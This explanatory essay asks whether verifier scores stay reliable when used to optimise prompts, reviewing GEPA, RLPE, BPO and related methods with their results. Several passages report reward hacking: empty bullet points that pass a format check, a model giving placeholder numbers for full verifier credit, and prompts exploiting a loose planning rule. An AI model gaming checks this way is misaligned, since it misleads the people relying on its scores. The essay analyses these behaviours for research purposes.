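# Do verifier rewards stay reliable when they are used to optimise prompts for language models?

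## Verifiers, rewards and prompt search without gradients

A large language model writes text in response to a prompt, which usually contains standing instructions and the user's question. The wording of the instructions affects how well the model does, sometimes by a lot, and people have mostly found good wording by trial and error. Prompt optimisation automates this search. A program tries many versions of the instructions, scores the answers each version produces, and keeps the versions with the best scores. The model that answers the questions is called the task model, and its weights, the billions of numbers set during training, do not change during the search.

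Prompt search without gradients depends entirely on the score. If a person had to mark every answer, the search would stop after a few dozen trials. An automatic check removes that limit, so the search can run through thousands of answers that no person reads.

### Three ways to score an answer

A verifier is a program that scores an answer by a fixed rule. *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on a family of openly released language models, describes a typical one for GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems. The program extracts the last number in the model's answer and gives a reward only if it matches the number in the answer key. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, lists other verifiers that run code against unit tests, pass a proof to a proof checker, look up a fact in a database or check who won a game. Some verifiers check only the form of an answer.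 *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduces IFEval, a benchmark built from 25 kinds of instruction that a short program can test, such as writing more than 400 words, using no commas, or giving an exact number of bullet points.

A learned reward model is a neural network trained on human judgements. People compare pairs of answers and mark the better one, and the network learns to predict their choices. It can then give any new answer a numerical score. These preference models provide the reward in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of turning a raw language model into an assistant. They can score qualities that no rule captures, such as whether a letter of condolence has the right tone, but the scores are estimates and some will be wrong.

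An LLM judge is a language model used for grading, often with a rubric, a written list of criteria with points for each. Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari (2026), in *PrefPO*, had GPT-4.1 grade prompts for readability, quality of specification and maintainability, with up to two points for each. The judge's grades were consistent from one run to the next but correlated only modestly with those of human raters (r = 0.36), who hardly agreed among themselves. An LLM judge is not strictly a verifier, because its verdict depends on which model does the judging and how that model interprets the rubric. The two are easy to confuse because a search receives a score or a preference from either, and some searches use both. In PrefPO, a judge compares pairs of answers and writes the feedback used to revise the prompts, while a programmatic check picks the final prompt on the instruction-following tasks.

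Verifiers became popular as rewards through a training method that *Tulu 3* named reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). RLVR keeps the RLHF procedure but replaces the reward model with a verifier. The model answers a question, the verifier scores the answer, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make rewarded answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Each scored attempt is called a rollout.

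*The Hitchhiker's Guide* gives the absence of reward-model error as the key advantage of this exchange. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) goes further: "The model cannot trick a compiler or a formal proof checker." Both add the caveat that a model may find solutions that pass the check without being right. This caveat deserves more weight than either work gives it. A proof checker leaves very little room for such solutions if it is given the right theorem, but unit tests cover only the inputs that somebody thought of, so incorrect code can still pass them.

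Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, describes reward models, test suites and judges as all compressing a rich goal into a narrow signal. A reward model reduces many human preferences to one number, a test suite covers a subset of the requirements, and a judge applies its own interpretation of the rubric. On this account, a verifier's errors come from what its rule leaves out, while a reward model's errors come from misjudgment.

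A fixed rule can also reject good answers. Zhou and colleagues concede that very few instructions can be fully checked by machine. If a model is asked to end an email with a set postscript, it may put the postscript in bold, and a plain text match then fails because of the formatting marks. Zhou and colleagues added a looser check that strips such marks and also tries the answer without its first or last line. This check passes some answers that break the rule, such as a reply that meets a word limit only after the program has dropped a line.

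### What the search maximises

Write q for a question, y for the task model's answer, and R(q, y) for the verifier's score, which is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Let p be a prompt. Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar (2026), in *RLPE*, state the aim as finding the p that maximises the expected accuracy:

Acc(p) = the average of R(q, y), over questions q from the task and over answers y that the task model gives to q under p

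Acc(p) averages over answers as well as questions because a language model can answer the same question differently on different runs. If the model uses prompt p to answer four questions five times each, and 13 of the 20 answers pass, the estimate of Acc(p) is 0.65. The exact value would require every question the prompt might be used with, so a search relies on a sample and can end up with a prompt that suits the sample better than the task.

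Neural networks normally learn by gradients: the training algorithm calculates how a tiny change in each weight would move the score, and shifts all the weights a little in the helpful direction. That calculation needs access to the inside of the model. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Black-Box Prompt Optimization*, use the term white-box for prompt methods with that access and black-box for those that only call the model from outside. A customer of a closed commercial model has black-box access, meaning that the customer can send inputs and read outputs and nothing more. Even with the weights to hand, a prompt is made of words, which do not come in tiny increments, and a pass-or-fail verdict has no slope to follow. So the search proceeds by trial, in rounds. A typical round goes like this:

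1. The task model answers a batch of questions under the current prompt.
2. The verifier scores each answer.
3. A second language model, the optimiser model, receives the prompt, the questions, the answers and the scores, and writes a revised prompt.
4. The task model answers the same batch under the revised prompt. If the average score has gone up, the revision stays in play. If not, the program discards it.

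The rounds continue until the budget runs out. Real systems add refinements. For example, GEPA, a widely used optimiser, also tests each surviving revision on a separate validation set and returns the prompt with the best average score there (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026, *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*).

Early methods were simpler. APE, from *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (2022), had a model propose a pool of instructions and searched it for the highest scorer. OPRO, from *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2023), showed a model the earlier prompts with their scores and had it write new ones. *Revisiting OPRO* (2024) reproduces a sample of the optimiser model's input for the task of finding a good opening phrase for answers to maths problems. "The answer is" scores 51 out of 100 and "Let's solve the problem" scores 72. Using no phrase scores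 40, which is better than two of the phrases on the list. The input also includes a couple of worked problems, but it doesn't explain why one phrase beat another, and the search does not need that explanation.

### Editing prompts and training a prompt writer

In direct search, the optimiser model is an off-the-shelf language model, and its weights do not change either. All information gained from the verifier accumulates in the prompts and their scores. APE, OPRO and GEPA all work this way.

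The other design trains the prompt writer by reinforcement learning. In RLPE, the writing model receives ten questions, the task model's answers and the verdicts on them, and writes a prompt meant to correct the failures. The task model then answers the same questions under the new prompt, and its accuracy is the writer's reward. Over many attempts, training adjusts the writer's weights to make prompts like the successful ones more likely. Only the writer receives gradients, so the task model can be a closed commercial product that provides nothing except answers. The finished prompt can be used without the writer.

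This is RLVR with an extra step, because the verifier scores what another model does after reading the prompt, not the prompt itself. The prompt is still plain text, but part of what the prompt-writing model has learned about earning high scores is stored in its weights, which nobody can read.

Whoever sets up the search decides how much to tell the prompt writer about the verifier. Singhal and colleagues tell theirs a lot. For a set of hard reasoning problems, their instructions explain that the grader looks for a closing line of the form "The answer is X." and marks only the X. They add that a change which improves the task model's thinking but leaves its reply unchanged has no value. These instructions are sensible, because a right answer in the wrong place scores zero. They also let the writer raise the score by fixing only the last line of the reply.

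### Proxy reward, true reward and reward hacking

The proxy reward is the score that the search maximises, which in the searches described here is the verifier's average, Acc(p). The true reward is how well the answers do what somebody wanted. It cannot be measured directly. As Wahi points out, researchers approximate it with independently written tests, expert review or some other imperfect measure, and ought to state what that measure covers. In practice, "true reward" means a separate and better measurement that the search did not optimise.

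Reward hacking is behaviour that raises the proxy reward while lowering the true reward or leaving it unimproved. Published definitions differ on borderline cases. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, and it covers when hacking is possible. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if there are two ways of behaving, A and B, such that the proxy ranks B above A and the true reward ranks A above B. For example, suppose a robot cleans a house with three rooms that matter equally. If the proxy counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen, though the owner would prefer the latter. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal is possible even though it ignores the kitchen, so whether an incomplete proxy is safe depends on what it leaves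 out.

However, safe proxies are rare. Skalse and colleagues prove that if all randomised policies are allowed, a pair of rewards is unhackable only when one of them is constant, meaning it gives every policy the same score. If the policies are restricted to a finite set, some useful unhackable pairs always exist, but a given verifier may not belong to one. Most scores are hackable in this sense, so knowing that a verifier is hackable does little to predict whether a particular prompt search will go wrong.

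*Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a definition closer to practice. It starts from a base policy, an ordinary way of behaving under which the proxy and true reward are correlated. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy lowers the true reward below that policy's level. For prompt search, the natural base is the starting prompt, so the test is whether the optimised prompt produces worse answers than the starting one. Biddulph and Carroll also require the true reward to fall. Wahi's definition is broader and includes exploits that raise the score without changing quality, as does the definition used here. The drawback is that this definition alone can't classify some prompts. For example, a prompt that only puts correct answers on the line where the grader looks for them also raises the proxy, and whether that is a hack or an improvement depends on whether the user wanted the answer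 on that line.

### Three empty bullet points

Suppose a developer wants short, useful answers in exactly three bullet points, and uses a verifier that checks only the number of bullet points. IFEval uses such a check, and *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) prints its code. The function counts the lines that begin with a hyphen or an asterisk and tests whether the total equals the required number. It does not test for any text after the hyphen, so a reply of three hyphens on three lines passes.

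In an invented example, the search begins with the prompt "Answer helpfully, in exactly three bullet points" and ten questions. Seven replies have three bullets and the other three have four, so the proxy reward is 0.7. A human reader finds that six of the ten replies are useful and also keep to the format, so the true reward is 0.6. The optimiser model then offers two revisions. One adds "Count your bullets before you reply", which raises the proxy to 0.9 and the true reward to 0.8. The other reads "Reply with three lines, each containing only a hyphen". Its replies all pass the check but are useless, so the proxy is 1.0 and the true reward is 0. The search therefore ranks the hyphen prompt first. This ranking does not depend on the exact numbers chosen, because three empty bullets are easier to produce reliably than three full ones, which gives the empty version an advantage wherever the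 check ignores content.

Developers already use this verifier as a training reward. *AM-Thinking-v1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model, gives the example of a user asking for stress-management tips in at least three bullet points and fewer than 100 words. The reward is 1 if the reply passes both checks and 0 otherwise. A reply of three hyphens with no text would score 1. Four good tips would get 0 under the printed code, because the function checks for exactly three bullet points, not at least three as the user asked.

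Replies similar to the empty bullets can appear even when nobody has optimised the prompt. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) gave DeepSeek V4 Pro a request along with a demand for exactly five numbers in the reply. The model replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4", and the verifier gave it full credit. Three LLM judges rated the reply 2.00 out of 10 on average for how well it answered the request. Without the demand for numbers, the same model's answer scored 9.33. LLM judges are fallible, but their preferences are unlikely to explain such a wide gap. A prompt search that started from this model would already have such replies among its rollouts, with full marks from the verifier.

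### The question in exact form

If a search replaces a starting prompt p₀ with an optimised prompt p₁, and the proxy Acc(p₁) is higher than Acc(p₀), is the true reward higher too?

One view is that verifier rewards generally stay reliable, because a verifier tests answers against something fixed, and a prompt that gets more answers right on new questions is a better prompt. A second view is that a search which keeps whatever scores well will pick up exploits of the verifier's mistakes along with real improvements. Singhal and colleagues, in their work on PrefPO, call this prompt hacking, and their LLM judge flagged it in 86% of the prompts from one optimiser and 37% of those from their own. Biddulph and Carroll offer a third view. They accept that such exploits occur, but argue that prompt search has an advantage because the exploits appear in plain language, where a person can find and remove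 them.

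## The view that checkable rewards produce better prompts

GEPA, RLPE and similar systems treat a higher verifier score as the mark of a better prompt. The case for this begins with the verifier's fixed rule, which persuasive writing cannot sway. A human marker or an LLM judge may give a wrong answer extra credit because it is long, polite or confident. The GSM8K verifier ignores everything in the reply except the last number. However persuasive a prompt is, its score depends only on whether the task model's answers match the key.

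This argument is strongest where answers are hard to guess. Answers to the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a blind guess passes about once in a thousand tries. If a new prompt raises the pass rate on AIME problems that the search never used, lucky guessing is unlikely to explain the improvement.

Holders of this view also think that a search can learn more from text than from a score. Researchers often run RLVR with an algorithm named GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). The model answers the same question several times, and training makes the answers that beat the group's average more likely and the rest less likely. The size of each push depends on the answer's advantage:

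advantage = (reward of this answer − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If one of six answers passes, its advantage is about 2 and each failed answer's is about −0.4. If all six fail, every reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing from that question.

Failed answers still come with text. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, argue that this text often explains what went wrong, as when a compiler prints an error message before the reward function reduces the failure to a 0. They tested this on kernels, small programs written for specialised chips. When GPT-4o had up to ten attempts at each kernel and saw the errors from every attempt, its kernels used 4.25% of the chip's vector capacity on average. With a single prompt written by GEPA, they used 26.85%. Some of the gain came from the chip's manual, because the feedback included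 pages that matched the error messages. But when GPT-4o could look up the manual directly, it reached only 16.33%.

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *P^2O*, used written feedback to improve GRPO. They picked the questions that a model answered correctly at most once in six tries, used GEPA to write prompts that helped with them, and trained the model on the resulting answers with the prompts removed. A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way on 5,000 maths problems averaged 63.0% on six other sets of maths problems, compared with 54.9% for GRPO alone with the same number of rollouts. When a single round of reflection replaced GEPA, the average fell to 50.4%, so GEPA's search seems to matter as well as the written feedback.

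A search needs fewer failures if it learns more from each one. Agrawal and colleagues say reinforcement learning usually takes tens of thousands of rollouts per task. Their GEPA runs on GPT-4.1 Mini, a commercial model, cost $86 in total for six tasks.

### How GEPA searches

GEPA is short for Genetic-Pareto. It can optimise a single prompt or a system with several, such as one model call that writes a search query and another that answers the question. Each call is a module with its own prompt. The developer supplies simple starting prompts, a set of questions with answers, a budget of rollouts, and a feedback function that returns a score together with some text. GEPA splits the questions into a feedback set and a validation set, then proceeds as follows:

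1. The candidate pool starts with the original system alone. GEPA scores it on every validation question.
2. GEPA draws a candidate from the pool and chooses one of its modules, taking the modules in turn.
3. The candidate answers a minibatch of three questions from the feedback set. GEPA records the reasoning, the outputs, the scores and the feedback text.
4. An optimiser model reads this record and writes a new prompt for the module. Its instructions tell it to work out what the task is, copy in any specialised facts that the feedback contains, and keep any general strategy that worked.
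5. The revised candidate answers the same three questions. If its average score has not improved, GEPA discards it.
6. If the score has improved, the revision joins the pool, and GEPA scores it on the whole validation set.
7. When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the candidate with the highest average validation score.

The "Pareto" in GEPA's name refers to how step 2 draws a candidate. In one run that Agrawal and colleagues show, revising the best prompt every time produced a single improvement, then used the rest of the budget on failed attempts to refine it. GEPA instead keeps every candidate that has the top score, alone or tied, on at least one validation question. It then drops any candidate that another one dominates, meaning that the other does at least as well on every question and better on at least one. The remaining candidates form the Pareto frontier, and each one's chance of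 selection is proportional to the number of questions on which it has the top score.

Suppose there are four validation questions. Prompt A passes the first three, prompt B passes only the fourth, and prompt C passes the first two. GEPA drops C because A passes every question that C does and one more. A leads on three questions and B on one, so GEPA revises A three times in four and B the rest of the time. A search that always chose the prompt with the best average would never return to B, even though B solves a question that A can't.

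Agrawal and colleagues compared this rule with two others on four tasks, using Qwen3 8B, a small open model, and changing only the rule. The frontier rule gained an average of 12.4 points over the starting prompts. Always revising the best candidate gained 6.1 points, and keeping the top four candidates gained 5.1.

The prompts GEPA produces are long and mostly sensible. One module writes the second search query for questions that need several documents, and its starting prompt is a single line naming the inputs and the output. GEPA's version explains that the first search usually finds only one of the entities involved, so the second query should target what is missing. For instance, if the first document gives the population of a small parish and the question is about the wider region, the query should name the region. A person could have written this advice, and the abridged prompt that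 Agrawal and colleagues print does not mention scoring, which counts in favour of the view, at least for this task.

### GEPA's results on six tasks

Agrawal and colleagues used six benchmarks. HotpotQA contains questions that need facts from several Wikipedia articles, and HoVer tests whether a system can find the articles needed to check a claim. IFBench tests whether a model follows constraints on its output, AIME-2025 and LiveBench-Math contain maths problems, and PUPA tests the handling of private information. GRPO changes the model's weights, so they could run it only on Qwen3 8B. The other comparison method, MIPROv2, is a prompt optimiser that searches for instructions and worked examples together, using a statistical model of which combinations score well. The figures below are percentage scores on test questions that the search did not use.

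| Task | Qwen3 8B: start | GRPO | MIPROv2 | GEPA | GPT-4.1 Mini: start | MIPROv2 | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.3 | 43.3 | 55.3 | 62.3 | 38.0 | 58.0 | 69.0 |
| HoVer | 35.3 | 38.7 | 47.3 | 52.3 | 46.3 | 48.3 | 51.7 |
| IFBench | 36.9 | 35.9 | 36.2 | 38.6 | 47.8 | 49.2 | 52.7 |
| AIME-2025 | 27.3 | 38.0 | 20.0 | 32.0 | 49.3 | 51.3 | 59.3 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 46.6 | 52.0 | 58.2 | 61.8 | 64.1 |
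| PUPA | 80.8 | 86.7 | 81.6 | 91.9 | 78.6 | 83.4 | 94.5 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 47.8 | 54.9 | 53.0 | 58.7 | 65.2 |

GEPA beats GRPO by 6 points on average, and most of that lead comes from HotpotQA and HoVer, where the prompts include instructions on how to search. GRPO scores higher on AIME-2025. The model answers each of that test's 30 problems five times, so the scores correspond to 57 correct answers out of 150 for GRPO, 48 for GEPA and 41 for the starting prompt.

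The well-known figure of 35 times fewer rollouts comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its final prompt after 678 rollouts and GRPO ran for 24,000. The comparison slightly favours GEPA, because it counts GEPA's rollouts up to its best prompt and GRPO's to the end of the run. GEPA's full budgets ranged from 1,839 to 7,051 rollouts, about a sixth of GRPO's on average, which is still a large reduction. Most of those rollouts were used to compute validation scores, and the optimiser model needed only 79 to 737 rollouts from the feedback set to produce the final prompts.

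Agrawal and colleagues report that GEPA beats MIPROv2 by "over 10%", but it does so only on its best tasks. Its average lead is 7.0 points with Qwen3 8B and 6.6 with GPT-4.1 Mini, on nearly equal budgets. Their example is a 12-point lead on AIME-2025 with Qwen3 8B, but more than half of that gap is due to MIPROv2 finishing 7 points below the starting prompt.

Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026) independently repeated part of this work with newer models. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, they ran the official GEPA code on DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B, with fixed scoring rules and no LLM judge. On 250 competition maths problems from MATH-500, the pass rate rose from 85.2% to 90.8% for DeepSeek and from 82.8% to 90.4% for Qwen. On HotpotQA, where Agrawal and colleagues had found their biggest gains, GEPA improved neither model, and with Qwen it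 returned the starting prompt.

A difference between the two HotpotQA experiments probably explains much of this. Agrawal and colleagues' system had to search for its documents, and GEPA improved the search queries. Giummarra and colleagues gave the model ten paragraphs that included the two relevant ones, so there were no queries to improve. The newer models were also already good at giving short answers from a text. GEPA's gains are real on some tasks, but they depend on how much the starting prompt can be improved.

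### Training a model to write prompts

GEPA relies on an existing model to diagnose failures. Another line of work trains the prompt writer instead, again using only a score from the task. *PRewrite* (Kong, Amba Hombaiah and colleagues, 2024) used one of Google's PaLM 2 models to rewrite a starting prompt and ran the result on a task model treated as a black box. It then updated the rewriter with PPO, an older algorithm related to GRPO. On GSM8K the score rose from 29.9% to 53.6%. The starting prompt was the single word "SOLUTION" with a stray quotation mark, and the winning one was "Provide a solution to the problem in a clear and concise manner." On a film-review task where the starting prompt already scored 96.3%, the gain was 0.3 points.

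*PRL* (Batorski, Kosmala and Swoboda, 2025) used GRPO to train a prompt-writing model that reasons before composing each prompt. The reward had separate parts for the layout of the model's own output, for answers in a permitted format and for correct answers. During training the model began adding invented worked examples to its prompts, though no part of the reward was for including them. On a task of telling subjective from objective sentences, accuracy was 77.95% with these examples and 66.75% without them. Across seven classification tasks PRL averaged 82.1%, against 75.6% for a set of human-written prompts and 81.1% for the best rival optimiser. It scored below a rival on summarisation and, narrowly, on GSM8K.

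Neither prompt writer received the task model's answers, so each had to infer from scores alone what a prompt should correct. Sayana, Todi and Jash (2026), at Google Research, introduced written feedback to this line of work by training a small prompt writer on past attempts stored with both scores and critiques. RLPE, from October 2026, gives its prompt writer the answers directly.

RLPE's prompt writer is the language model Qwen 3.5 9B. It reads ten traces, each containing the question, the task model's reasoning and reply, the correct answer and the verdict. The writer then produces one prompt for the whole benchmark and receives the pass rate on the same ten questions as its reward. A badly formatted prompt receives a reward of −0.1. RLPE doesn't use an LLM judge or show the writer examples of good prompts.

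Singhal and colleagues trained a separate writer for each of three benchmarks: Enigmata, a collection of puzzles; BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH), a set of reasoning problems; and PlanBench, which asks for a sequence of moves that turns one arrangement of blocks into another. The task model was gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, set to low reasoning effort. For training, they kept only about a thousand questions per benchmark, which the task model answered correctly more often with good prompts than with poor ones. They left the test questions unfiltered. Each run had 50 steps and produced 12,800 prompts in 9 to 14 hours on five GPUs. At ten questions per prompt, that is roughly 128,000 answers from the task model, so the claim that a few rollouts suffice applies only to using the trained writer, which needs ten traces, and not to RLPE's training.

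The writer is given the correct answers to ten questions and is rewarded on the same ten, so a prompt that listed the answers would score well in training. Singhal and colleagues instruct the writer to produce a prompt that works for every question in the benchmark, but the reward does not enforce this. The test scores do provide a check, because they come from other questions, where the leaked answers would not help.

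The table gives those test scores as the share of questions passed. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, two large commercial models, wrote prompts from the same instructions and traces without training. TextGrad is an optimiser in which a language model criticises the current prompt and then edits it. TextGrad and GEPA both used GPT-5.6 Sol as their optimiser model.

| Source of the prompt | Enigmata | BBEH | PlanBench |
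|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline prompt | about 0.35 | about 0.15 | about 0.05 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, untrained | about 0.40 | about 0.20 | about 0.22 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, trained with RLPE | 0.516 | 0.275 | 0.466 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.448 | 0.230 | 0.435 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.414 | 0.222 | 0.581 |
| GEPA | below RLPE | below RLPE | 0.508 |
| TextGrad | below RLPE | below RLPE | 0.515 |

RLPE leads on Enigmata and BBEH. On PlanBench it is well behind Claude Opus 5 and somewhat behind both optimisers, GEPA and TextGrad. GEPA also beat it by more than ten points on a fourth benchmark, which none of the prompt-writing models had trained on. The comparison puts RLPE at a disadvantage because its score is the average of ten prompts, while GEPA and TextGrad could test many prompts on hundreds of validation questions and keep the best. But RLPE also had an advantage on the first three benchmarks, because its prompt-writing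 model had made thousands of training attempts on them and the two commercial models had no such training.

The trained writer appears to have learned mainly to make the task model put more effort into reasoning. One of its prompts for BBEH forbids words such as "probably" and "maybe", requires every step to be explicit, and tells the model not to reduce its effort because a problem looks complex. Singhal and colleagues chose benchmarks on which gpt-oss-20b gains roughly 10 to 15 points or more at higher reasoning effort. RLPE's gains were similar, at 16.8 points on Enigmata and 12.2 on BBEH. Most people would consider more careful reasoning a real improvement, though a user might get much of it by raising the reasoning effort setting.

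### The same rule in the search and in the test

Nearly all these figures come from the same kind of verifier that guided the search, so strictly they show improvement only by the verifier's measure. Testing on new questions can reveal a prompt that suits only the old ones, but it can't reveal a mistake in the verifier's rule, because the same mistake affects the scores on the new questions.

How much this matters depends on the rule. An answer key for hard problems lets few wrong answers through, but it can easily miss right ones. Let c be the share of replies that contain the right answer, and v the share of those that the program recognises. If wrong answers almost never pass, then:

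score ≈ c × v

If c is 0.6 and v is 0.8, the score is 0.48. A prompt that only tidies the last line of the model's answer might raise v to 0.95, which would raise the score to 0.57 even though the model solved no more problems.

Giummarra and colleagues separate correct content from a complete, readable final answer. They attribute DeepSeek's gain on MATH-500 mainly to more of its final answers being complete and readable. Qwen's gain on the same problems was similar in size but reflected more correct answers. A reader could not tell the two cases apart from the verifier's score alone.

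In an extreme example, Agrawal and colleagues reversed GEPA's goal and searched for prompts that lower the score. The resulting prompt mixed trivia about honey and the Nile into the instructions, and GPT-5 Mini's score on AIME-2025 fell from 76% to 10%. They read the replies and found that most ended with the literal placeholder "<final answer>" instead of a number. From the score alone, a reader would have concluded that the model could no longer do the maths.

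Batorski and colleagues tested methods on GSM8K under two rules. PRL scored 86.2% when the model could reason before answering and 29.3% when the rule accepted only a bare number. It was the best method under the strict rule and close to the best under the looser one, so the ranking of methods changed less than the scores did.

A few results did use one measure for the search and another for the test. Kong and colleagues trained PRewrite with several rewards and scored the resulting prompts by exact matches with the answer key. On Natural Questions, a set of short factual questions, the starting prompt scored 24.1%. Training on exact matches raised this to 29.3%, and training on F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words, raised it to 30.6%. Training on perplexity, a measure of how unlikely the task model finds the correct answer, lowered it to 12.7%, about half the starting score.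 Perplexity also lowered the score on news classification, from 76.9% to 60.1%. Yet perplexity, too, is a fixed calculation against the answer key, with no judge to flatter. A fixed rule therefore doesn't make a reward reliable unless it measures something close to what the user wants.

IFBench is a weaker test of the same kind. Its 58 types of constraint do not appear in the training data, so the verifier applies new rules, though these still concern the form of a reply. GEPA gained 1.7 points there with Qwen3 8B and 4.9 with GPT-4.1 Mini, far less than its average gains of 9.6 and 12.2. GRPO and MIPROv2 both left Qwen3 8B slightly below its starting score. A variant of GEPA that combines modules from two successful candidates fell much further, from 36.9% to 28.2%. GEPA returns the candidate with the best validation score, and the starting prompt is always in the pool. The prompt this variant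 chose must therefore have scored at least as well as the starting prompt on the familiar constraints, even though it did worse on the new ones.

The best evidence for the view comes from PlanBench. Singhal and colleagues trained their writer on a version of the task that accepts any legal plan. After training, they noticed that many prompts from GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 instructed the task model to put every block on the table and rebuild from there, which works for any arrangement but takes far more moves than necessary. They switched the test to an official variant that instructs the task model to minimise the time taken and accepts only the shortest plans, and had every writer compose new prompts from traces of that variant. The scores in the table come from this stricter test. RLPE's writer raised the pass rate from about 5% to 47% under a rule that was not used in its training.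 Its score was 15.9 points lower than under the looser rule, while GPT-5.6 Sol's was 23.0 points lower and Claude Opus 5's was 20.3 points lower.

Singhal and colleagues describe the long plans as an exploit that the commercial models discovered. It must have been easy to find, because they told every prompt writer that a plan need not be the shortest. One of the resulting prompts includes the line "extra moves cost nothing". That is good advice for a user who wants any legal plan, but a user who needs to limit the number of moves would get a worse plan that still received full marks under the looser rule.

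## What has been reported as better alignment

Most of the gains described so far are in accuracy on maths problems, puzzles and factual questions. Some researchers also report that a better prompt makes a model better aligned, meaning that it behaves more as people want. Alignment can mean that a model follows instructions exactly, that people like its answers, or that it declines to help with something dangerous. A verifier can check only the parts of alignment that somebody has reduced to a rule.

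Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Black-Box Prompt Optimization*, trained a model to rewrite users' requests. Trivedi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Align-Pro*, trained such a model against a reward and analysed how close this can come to fine-tuning the task model's own weights. Mahmud, Nakamura and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Aware Prompt Optimization for Aligning Black-Box Large Language Models*, chose prompts for systems that generate several answers and keep one. Agrawal and colleagues tested GEPA on output constraints and on a privacy task. The table sorts these claims by what produced the score.

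| Work | What counted as better | What scored it | Strict verifier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Answers preferred to those from the original request | GPT-4 and Claude as judges | No |
| Trivedi and colleagues | Higher reward, preferred answers | Reward model, GPT-4 as judge | No |
| Mahmud and colleagues, reasoning tasks | Correct answers | Match with an answer key | Yes |
| Mahmud and colleagues, helpfulness and summaries | Higher reward | Reward models | No |
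| Agrawal and colleagues, IFBench | Output constraints met | Short programs | Yes |
| Agrawal and colleagues, PUPA | Good replies with few private details revealed | LLM judge with a list of details | No |

The strict checks test whether answers are correct and whether replies have the required form. Claims about preference, helpfulness or harm are based on scores from neural networks.

### Rewriting requests to match preferences

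Black-Box Prompt Optimization (BPO) is older than GEPA and involves no search. A small model rewrites each request before the task model reads it. It learned to do this from preference data, in which each request comes with two answers, one marked as better. Cheng and colleagues built it in three steps:

1. They sampled 15,000 requests with their answers from four public datasets and kept about 14,400 after filtering.
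2. ChatGPT compared the two answers for correctness, helpfulness and harmlessness, then rewrote the request so that it would lead to answers like the better one.
3. They trained Llama 2 7B, a small open model, to turn each original request into the rewritten one.

The finished rewriter receives only the request, so it has to predict what a good answer would contain. GPT-4 chose the better answer in just over a third of the rewriter's training pairs, so the phrase "human preferences" only partly describes the data.

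GPT-4 and Claude compared answers to BPO's rewritten requests with answers to the originals on four sets of questions. The table shows BPO's win rate minus its loss rate, in percentage points.

| Task model | GPT-4 as judge | Claude as judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 22.0 | 19.3 |
| GPT-4 | 10.1 | 9.2 |
| Claude Instant 1.2 | 12.9 | 8.5 |
| Claude 2 | 8.8 | 7.1 |
| Google's text-bison | 20.5 | 14.3 |

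Two judges from different companies agree on the direction every time, so a quirk of one model can't explain the result. But both may favour thorough answers. GPT-4 was instructed to ignore length but to consider depth and level of detail, which BPO's rewrites often ask for. In one example, a user asks what would have happened if Alan Turing had not cracked the Enigma code, and three rounds of rewriting turn this into a request for a detailed analysis covering the length of the war, casualties and the Holocaust. A judge looking for detail will probably prefer the resulting answer, but a user who wanted a short one would not. Cheng and colleagues list such over-specification among BPO's errors, but they did not have people compare the answers.

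The preference data seems to matter. When GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrote the requests without it, the margin, as judged by GPT-4, fell from 22.0 points to 4.6.

Cheng and colleagues also say that BPO outperforms two ways of training the task model itself, RLHF with PPO and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the weights on preference pairs without a separate reward model. On two sizes of Vicuna, an open model, BPO beat PPO by 13.8 and 7.9 points with GPT-4 as the judge. Its margins over DPO were 0.2 and 0.9 points, which is a tie. Those averages give four test sets equal weight, although one has 80 questions and another 252. If every question counted equally, DPO would be slightly ahead on both models. A more useful finding is that DPO and BPO together beat DPO alone by 12.8 and 11.2 points.

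BPO also changes some requests to make them safer. For most of the training data, ChatGPT was instructed to make any unsafe request "completely harmless" while keeping the topic. The task model then answers a different question from the one the user asked. The win rates do not measure how often this happened or whether it reduced harm, because GPT-4's criteria did not mention harm.

### How much of fine-tuning a prompt can replace

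Trivedi and colleagues place a trainable prompt writer in front of a frozen task model, a design close to RLPE's. They measure the gap between this pair and a task model fine-tuned by RLHF, and split it into two parts:

gap = Δ₁ + Δ₂

Δ₁ = average reward of the fine-tuned model − average reward of the frozen model on the original prompts

Δ₂ = average reward of the frozen model on the original prompts − its average reward on the rewritten prompts

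Suppose the fine-tuned model averages 8, the frozen model averages 5 on the original prompts, and rewriting the prompts raises the frozen model's average to 7. Then Δ₁ is 3, Δ₂ is −2 and the remaining gap is 1. The prompt writer can narrow the gap only by making Δ₂ more negative, because Δ₁ depends only on the two task models.

Training maximises the reward minus a penalty for drifting from the writer's initial behaviour, and a number λ sets the size of the penalty. The best possible writer under this rule has a simple form:

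new probability of a rewrite ∝ old probability × exp(R / λ)

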